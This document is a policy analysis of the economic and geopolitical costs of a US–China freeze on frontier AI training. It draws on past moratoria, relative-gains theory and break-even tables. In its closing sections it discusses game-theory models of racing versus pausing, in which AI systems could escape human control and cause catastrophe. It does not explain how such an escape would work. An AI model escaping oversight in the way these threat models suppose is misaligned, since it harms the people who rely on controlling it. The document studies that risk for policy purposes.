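Fiber that sat unused for five years was still worth connecting, but an AI chip left idle that long would lose more than two-thirds of its value if AI hardware follows the old pattern for computers. AI hardware hasn't followed that pattern lately, because shortages raised computer prices and chip rents in 2026, but a freeze would ease those shortages.

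A freeze might also keep chips in use longer. Companies seem to have replaced personal computers sooner in the late 1990s because each new version of Windows and Office needed a faster machine. They seem to have kept computers longer once software changed more slowly. If AI models stopped growing, old chips could keep running them for years, though newer chips might use less electricity.

### Scale and the choice of cases

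The drilling moratorium mostly shows the effects of layoffs and idle equipment, which make up a small part of the estimated cost of a research halt. More than four-fifths of that cost comes from households spending less after share prices fall. A state can also absorb a shock to one local industry in ways that a national economy can't. The moratorium cut spending by $1.8 billion, while a research halt could cut it by $340 billion in a country where AI companies make up nearly half of the main stock index.

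The telecom bust included a stock-market crash, but the September 2001 terrorist attacks and a wave of accounting scandals also hurt the economy, and nobody ordered the spending to stop. Two mild episodes also don't show how likely a severe one is. InternetNews compared the fiber glut with the nineteenth-century railroad booms, which ended in the depressions of 1873 and 1893.

### A known end date

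The drilling companies kept their crews because they expected the halt to end within six months, but they told the federal economists that they couldn't keep them through a much longer one. In his July study, Mason estimated that the six-month halt would eliminate about 12,000 jobs nationwide and that a permanent ban would, in the worst case, eliminate more than 400,000 (E&P Magazine, 2010).

A two-year training freeze would last four times as long as the moratorium was meant to, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has no end date. Labs could probably keep their best researchers by moving them to products or safety work, but a small supplier with no other customers could not wait two years.

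Work may not resume as soon as an ordered halt officially ends. The government lifted the drilling moratorium in October 2010, several weeks early, but issued no new permits until March 2011, according to The New American, a magazine hostile to the policy. Companies that had planned for a six-month halt waited about nine months. Federal forecasters had assumed that drilling would resume at its old pace when they estimated lost oil production, but they warned that delays from new rules or slow permits could have a much larger long-term effect than the moratorium itself. Labs would face the same problem after a training freeze if they needed a regulator's approval before their first large run.

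## Whether the preserved lead is worth the loss

All the costs estimated so far are absolute losses. A government that sees China as a rival will also consider which country ends up ahead. It might accept a large loss if a freeze left American AI with a larger lead than it would otherwise have.

### Why a rival's gain can count as a loss

Political scientists argued for years about whether countries make this kind of trade. Realists, who think countries must look after themselves because no world government protects them, expected countries to reject deals that help a rival more than them. Liberal institutionalists expected countries to accept any deal that left them better off.

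Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made the realist case and expressed it as a formula:

value of a deal = own gain − *k* × (partner's gain − own gain)

The weight *k* measures how much a state minds falling behind. Grieco thought it was above zero even between allies. In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) applied the formula to a deal that gives one state 25 and its partner 60, a gap of 35. If *k* is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, to the first state, so it accepts. If *k* is 1, the deal is worth −10 and the state refuses. Lieshout pointed out that the formula is more favorable to cooperation than Grieco's description of realism, in which a state turns down any deal that helps its partner more.

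Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens without a deal. A country facing invasion will join an alliance even if its ally gains more, because the alternative is destruction. By the same reasoning, a freeze should be judged against the lead the United States would have without one, rather than against today's lead. A freeze that preserves half of the American lead is a relative gain if China would otherwise catch up completely, but even one that preserves all of it is a relative loss if the lead would otherwise grow.

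Snidal (1991) argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern over relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states, but a much smaller one when there are more. Suppose a deal gives country A 10 and country B 12, while country C stays out. A falls 2 behind B but moves 10 ahead of C, so even a government that cares only about its position relative to others may want to sign. Frontier AI is close to the two-country case, since no third country has labs that rival those of the United States and China.

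Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained states' concern with relative gains by their circumstances instead of assuming that some care more about rank. In Powell's model, a state that gains more today may be able to use its advantage in a later war. The other state can safely accept an unequal deal if war would be too destructive for anyone to start, but not if war is a real option. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) describes this as a confusion of cause and effect, since a state's security explains its worry about relative gains. The post adds that the usual argument for long-run cooperation fails if one side can eliminate the other, because there would be no next round.

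The weight *k* on relative gains should therefore be high between the United States and China. The Open University's *China and the USA* explains that even many realists think relative gains matter mainly against a powerful and hostile rival. How high *k* should be depends on what a lead in AI can do. A seven-month lead in writing software is worth losing some export sales, but the same lead might be worth almost any loss if it let one country disable the other's defenses.

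### Who else would lose from a freeze

China has much less money at stake. NDTV reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are expected to spend more than $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027, and that US venture capital funding passed $400 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly all of it for AI startups. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, has announced a plan to spend a little over $53 billion over three years. That averages about $18 billion a year, less than 2% of the four American companies' expected spending in 2027.

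Alibaba is only one company, so computing power is a better measure of the whole country. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the US having ten times as much computing power as China. If spending follows the same ratio, China would spend about $80 billion to the hyperscalers' $800 billion. That would be 0.4% of China's roughly $20 trillion economy, while the hyperscalers' budget is 2.7% of the American one.

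The same ten-to-one ratio gives a very rough idea of the share values at risk. AI-linked companies make up about 45% of the S&P 500, or $31 trillion. If their Chinese counterparts were worth a tenth of that, a 25% fall in both groups' shares would erase $7.7 trillion in the United States, or 26% of a year's output, and $0.8 trillion in China, or 4%. Chinese families also keep most of their savings in property and bank deposits, so a fall in share prices would reduce their spending less than it would in the United States. The ratio is only a guess for share values, because companies such as Alibaba earn most of their money from businesses like online shopping, but the true ratio would have to be very different to reverse the comparison.

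Some of America's partners could lose a larger share of their output than the United States would. The US and China account for more than three-quarters of the world's net demand for imported AI equipment, according to IMF figures in The Korea Times. When they stop ordering, most of the factories that lose work are in Taiwan and South Korea. A research halt might cut the hyperscalers' yearly spending by $340 billion. If three-quarters of that would have gone abroad, foreign suppliers would lose $255 billion in sales. If half of those sales would have gone to Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies together produce about $3 trillion a year, the two would lose sales worth more than 4% of their output. Their output would fall by less than that, because part of each server's price pays for American chip design and parts from other countries.

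Markets already treat South Korea this way. A sell-off of AI shares took 5.5% off the country's main stock index on the day in October when the IMF published its forecasts. Japan is exposed through its suppliers of chipmaking machines and materials, and through SoftBank's investments. A freeze would reduce the value of SoftBank's stake in OpenAI even if Japanese factories stayed busy.

In the IMF's crash scenario, US output ends up 1.8% lower and world output 1.1% lower. Since the United States produces about a quarter of world output, this implies that other countries lose about 0.9% on average, half the US percentage. The gap is narrower in Bloomberg Economics' scenario, where the world loses $1.6 trillion in the first year. About $450 billion of that is American, so other countries lose around 1.3% of output on average.

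If China loses 0.9% in the IMF's scenario, that is $180 billion a year, against $540 billion for the United States. With *k* at 0.7, Grieco's formula gives:

−540 − 0.7 × (−180 + 540) = −792

A freeze would leave the United States $540 billion worse off, plus the equivalent of another $252 billion because China would lose less. The American economy would shrink slightly relative to China's, from 150% of its size to a little under 149%. In economic terms alone, a freeze would therefore probably hurt the United States both absolutely and relative to China. Any relative gain would have to come from AI capabilities.

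A freeze would also weaken the American side by damaging the economies of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. All three help to contain China militarily, and they fund this from their economies.

### What a freeze would do to the lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). Finke's figure of seven months for the lead is within that range.

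Whether a freeze preserves the American lead depends on the kind of limit. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that if all countries hold back together, they keep their relative positions and no one suffers a disadvantage. But if a treaty banned every country from training models better than today's best, American labs would have to stop at once, while Chinese labs could keep training until they reached the American level. The lead would then disappear within about a year without anyone breaking the treaty. To preserve it, a treaty would have to stop China from training up to the American level, as a very low computing cap would, or freeze each country at its current level. China would have an obvious reason to reject either.

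The American lead could also shrink under a strict treaty. Chinese researchers could learn American methods from published papers or stolen files, and running a larger number of weaker models might make up for some of the difference in quality. *The Tragedy of Productivity* itself cites espionage and independent discovery as reasons nobody may be able to monopolize advanced AI.

It is also unclear whether the lead would grow or shrink without a freeze. In an essay on how AI competition could look in 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and writes that the American task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". A mutual freeze would stop the United States from using that advantage for training. If AI systems do more of the work of AI research, the country with ten times as many chips might pull further ahead each year. In that case,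 a freeze would protect China from falling further behind. But Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier despite their shortage of chips, which suggests that having ten times as many chips gives less than a tenfold advantage.

The US would keep more of its lead in computing than of its lead in models. Even if both countries had equally good models, the one with more chips could run more copies of them. A halt on research alone would let China build data centers and catch up in computing too. Halting data center construction in both countries would preserve the gap but cost more.

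### How much the lead must be worth

The break-even value of a month of lead is the cost of a freeze divided by the number of months of lead it saves. For example, during a two-year research halt, lower spending by households and companies would cost about 2.1% of GDP a year, or $1.26 trillion over two years in a $30 trillion economy. If weaker productivity also lowers output by 0.5% in the first year and 1% in the second, that adds $450 billion, for a total of $1.71 trillion.

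The table assumes the lead is seven months today. Each cell shows how much one month of lead must be worth for the freeze to break even, given how much of today's lead the freeze preserves and how large the lead would be after two years without a freeze.

| Share of the lead preserved | Lead would vanish without a freeze | Lead would shrink to 3 months | Lead would stay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
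| 100% | $240 billion | $430 billion | No gain |
| 75% | $330 billion | $760 billion | Relative loss |
| 50% | $490 billion | $3.4 trillion | Relative loss |
| 25% | $980 billion | Relative loss | Relative loss |

A freeze that preserves half of the lead leaves 3.5 months. If the lead would otherwise have shrunk to three months, the country would pay $1.71 trillion for an extra half month. The cost per month gained depends far more on the two assumptions about the lead than on the total cost of the freeze. If interest-rate cuts replaced half of the lost spending, the total cost would fall to $1.08 trillion, and the $430 billion per month in the table would fall to $270 billion. Changing the preserved share from 100% to 50% would raise that $430 billion eightfold.

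The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on its military, so $430 billion for a month of lead is about five months of that budget. Whether this is expensive depends on what the lead prevents. If falling behind China in AI could lead to a defeat that costs the country a full year of output, or $30 trillion, four months of extra lead would have to make that defeat 5.7 percentage points less likely to justify their $1.71 trillion cost. If the worst plausible result were $3 trillion in lost exports and influence, the four months would have to reduce its probability by 57 percentage points, which is hard to believe. In dollar terms, this is Powell's argument that the lead is worth the price of a freeze only if a rival could turn it into something close to military dominance.

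Applying Grieco's weight to the economic losses raises the break-even value further. If China lost $360 billion over the two years, the US would lose $1.35 trillion more than China. With *k* at 0.7, that difference counts as another $945 billion in losses, and the break-even value rises from $430 billion to about $660 billion a month.

A longer freeze reduces output more, but it can't preserve more than today's seven-month lead. If productivity growth is half a percentage point lower for ten years, the lost output adds up to $8.25 trillion, even if household spending recovers immediately. A government that cared only about its lead would therefore prefer a short freeze, and probably no freeze at all unless it expected China to catch up soon.

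### Lost profits and lost output

The break-even calculation uses lost output because share prices would give a misleading answer in two ways.

A company's lost profit is often someone else's gain. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000 that costs $10,000 to make. It can charge that much because rivals' chips are worse and supply is short. After a research halt, many idle chips go on sale and the price falls to $20,000. Nvidia earns $10,000 less on each chip, but an American cloud company that buys one pays $10,000 less, so the United States as a whole loses nothing even though Nvidia's shareholders do. If the buyer is German, the United States does lose the $10,000, because that profit used to come from abroad.

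The same is true of AI labs' profits. If rivals caught up during a freeze and the leading lab had to cut its prices, its investors would see that as a disaster, but hospitals and law firms would benefit from paying less for the same model.

Foreign shareholders make the gap between private and national losses wider. Suppose AI shares fall by $10 trillion. Foreigners own about 30% of US shares, so they bear around $3 trillion of that. If a third of the remaining $7 trillion was the value of high prices that American customers will no longer have to pay, those customers gain $2.3 trillion. The net loss to Americans is then $4.7 trillion, less than half of the headline figure. (The true share might be much smaller or larger than a third, and the sum still leaves out benefits that companies never captured as profit.)

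This also means estimates of the wealth effect are probably a little too high, because they include shareholders' spending cuts but not any extra spending by customers who pay less for AI.

The other mistake is to count the preserved lead twice. The share prices of American AI companies already reflect investors' best guess about whether Chinese rivals will take those companies' customers. Suppose a lab's shares would be worth $100 without a freeze. A freeze takes away $30 of profit from future models but saves $5 of profit that the lab would have lost to Chinese competitors, so the shares fall to $75. An analyst who then subtracts $5 from the $25 fall to account for the preserved lead counts that $5 twice and wrongly puts the cost at $20.

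Share prices already include the commercial value of the lead, but not its value to people who don't own the shares, such as soldiers who would face a weaker enemy. Only those public benefits can be counted against the loss. The same applies to the break-even table, because the fall in household spending behind the $1.71 trillion comes from those share prices. The $430 billion a month needed to break even has to come from security and political influence alone.

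### What Washington and Beijing said in September

President Trump objected to Amodei's September proposal on the grounds of competition with China. He described a conspiracy against AI and data centers and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to the Los Angeles Times. The post continued, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also argued that US laws already ban companies from creating dangerous technologies and punish them for the damage their products do.

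This objection is strong against a freeze that binds only the United States. China would catch up in six months to a year and could spend the rest of the two years pulling ahead. The United States would pay the whole cost and end up behind. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, raised a similar objection in 2025 to a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically important work. It predicted that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

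But few people propose a unilateral pause. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most supporters of a pause want a mutual one, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China must also sign. The essay estimates that the other rules safety advocates want would affect the race by only 1% or 2%. Amodei's plan also ends with an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, although democracies would go first.

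China also rejected the plan. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would "serve the interests of no one", according to NDTV. The rejection counts somewhat against Trump's claim that China was pleased, but it is weak evidence about where China's interests lie. Guo may have objected to a group of democracies setting the terms first, and a government that expected to benefit from an American slowdown would have little reason to say so.

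The rejection matters more for the break-even table, because the table's better outcomes all require Chinese cooperation. China has no reason to sign a treaty whose purpose is to keep it seven months behind, and a government that presents a freeze at home as a way to stay ahead of China makes China less likely to sign. The two countries would need some other reason to agree.

### Adding avoided catastrophe to the sum

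For supporters of a freeze, that reason is the danger of losing control of AI, which threatens both countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when this danger would make a ban on superintelligence serve each country's own interest. In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe. The harm from it, *C*, falls on both countries and can be greater than 1.

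As a simplified example, suppose China has paused, and the United States would have a 60% chance of winning if it also paused and a 90% chance if it raced and avoided catastrophe. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), pausing is worth 0.6. Racing carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe with harm *C*, so it is worth 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15 × *C*, or 0.765 − 0.15*C*. The two are equal when *C* is 1.1, so the United States should pause if catastrophe would be more than 1.1 times as bad as winning would be good. If the loser keeps some of the benefits and *W* is only 0.7, the threshold falls to about 0.5.

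Trump's slogan amounts to setting *W* at 1. Even at that value, the United States should join a mutual pause in this example if it thinks losing control would be somewhat worse than winning would be good. If China keeps racing, an American pause removes only part of the danger, because a Chinese system could also escape control. A country can therefore prefer a mutual pause and still refuse to pause alone.

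Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations:

| Situation | What the countries do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear catastrophe far more than losing |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, otherwise both race | Both prefer a mutual pause but fear being cheated |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The follower is less afraid and sees a chance to overtake |
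| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival outweighs fear of catastrophe |

Preemption is most likely when the two countries are nearly level, because a small burst of speed could then decide the race. A freeze that lets China draw level might therefore be harder to maintain than one that keeps the gap, even though China would be more willing to sign it. In the model, if a catastrophe would be harmful enough, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, to a problem of trust. Snidal found that relative gains matter much less when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma.

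The paper's logic is more useful than its numbers, because the 15% risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely, and the model assumes a pause is perfectly safe. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 statement calling for the ban. Real governments may not fear catastrophe enough to pause. Trump, for one, had dismissed the risk.

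The table shows how much a two-year research halt would have to lower the probability of catastrophe to justify its $1.71 trillion cost, ignoring any value from the preserved lead.

| What a catastrophe would cost the United States | Reduction in probability needed |
|---|---|
| One year of output, $30 trillion | 5.7 points |
| All household wealth, about $205 trillion | 0.8 points |
| Every American life, at $10 million each, about $3,400 trillion | 0.05 points |

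US regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that standard, a freeze would be worthwhile if it removed a one-in-2,000 chance of human extinction. Avoiding catastrophe can therefore outweigh the economic loss at probabilities far below the 15% that Roussel and colleagues use, which is why supporters of a freeze give so little attention to its effect on share prices.

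The weak point is the assumption that a freeze lowers the risk at all. A freeze that ends before anyone has learned to control more capable systems only postpones the danger. It could even increase the danger if a secret project got ahead, or if labs rushed to use two years' worth of new chips on the day training resumed.

Gan's model of this problem divides a lab's computing among customers, capabilities research, and safety research. If the lab develops AI at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The lab could instead put all its computing into safety research first and develop the same models about a year later. Because its computing quadruples in that year, it can repeat the original development schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. In the model, this lowers the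 probability of catastrophe to 8%.

Gan thinks a year is the longest the leading country can delay before its rival catches up, so a year's delay would use the American lead for safety instead of preserving it. A mutual freeze would extend the deadline, which might matter a great deal. In Gan's scenario, a lab needs at least 17 months of full-time safety research to reduce the danger to about 1% a month, and nobody has measured how productive that research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the one-year deadline.

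Safety research also uses computing that labs could sell to customers to soften the economic blow. Estimates of the cost of a research halt assume that labs sell their idle computing to customers. In Gan's model, a pause that gives all the computing to customers builds no safety knowledge, and the models already in use remain dangerous. Under the policy that cuts the risk to 8%, customers lose all the value of AI services in the first two years and 13% of it over five years. If safety research is as productive as in the central case, the policy that reaches 8% with the smallest loss to customers starts with only seven and a half months devoted entirely to safety. The lab then continues safety research with spare computing while it develops the models, and customers lose 4.1% over five years.
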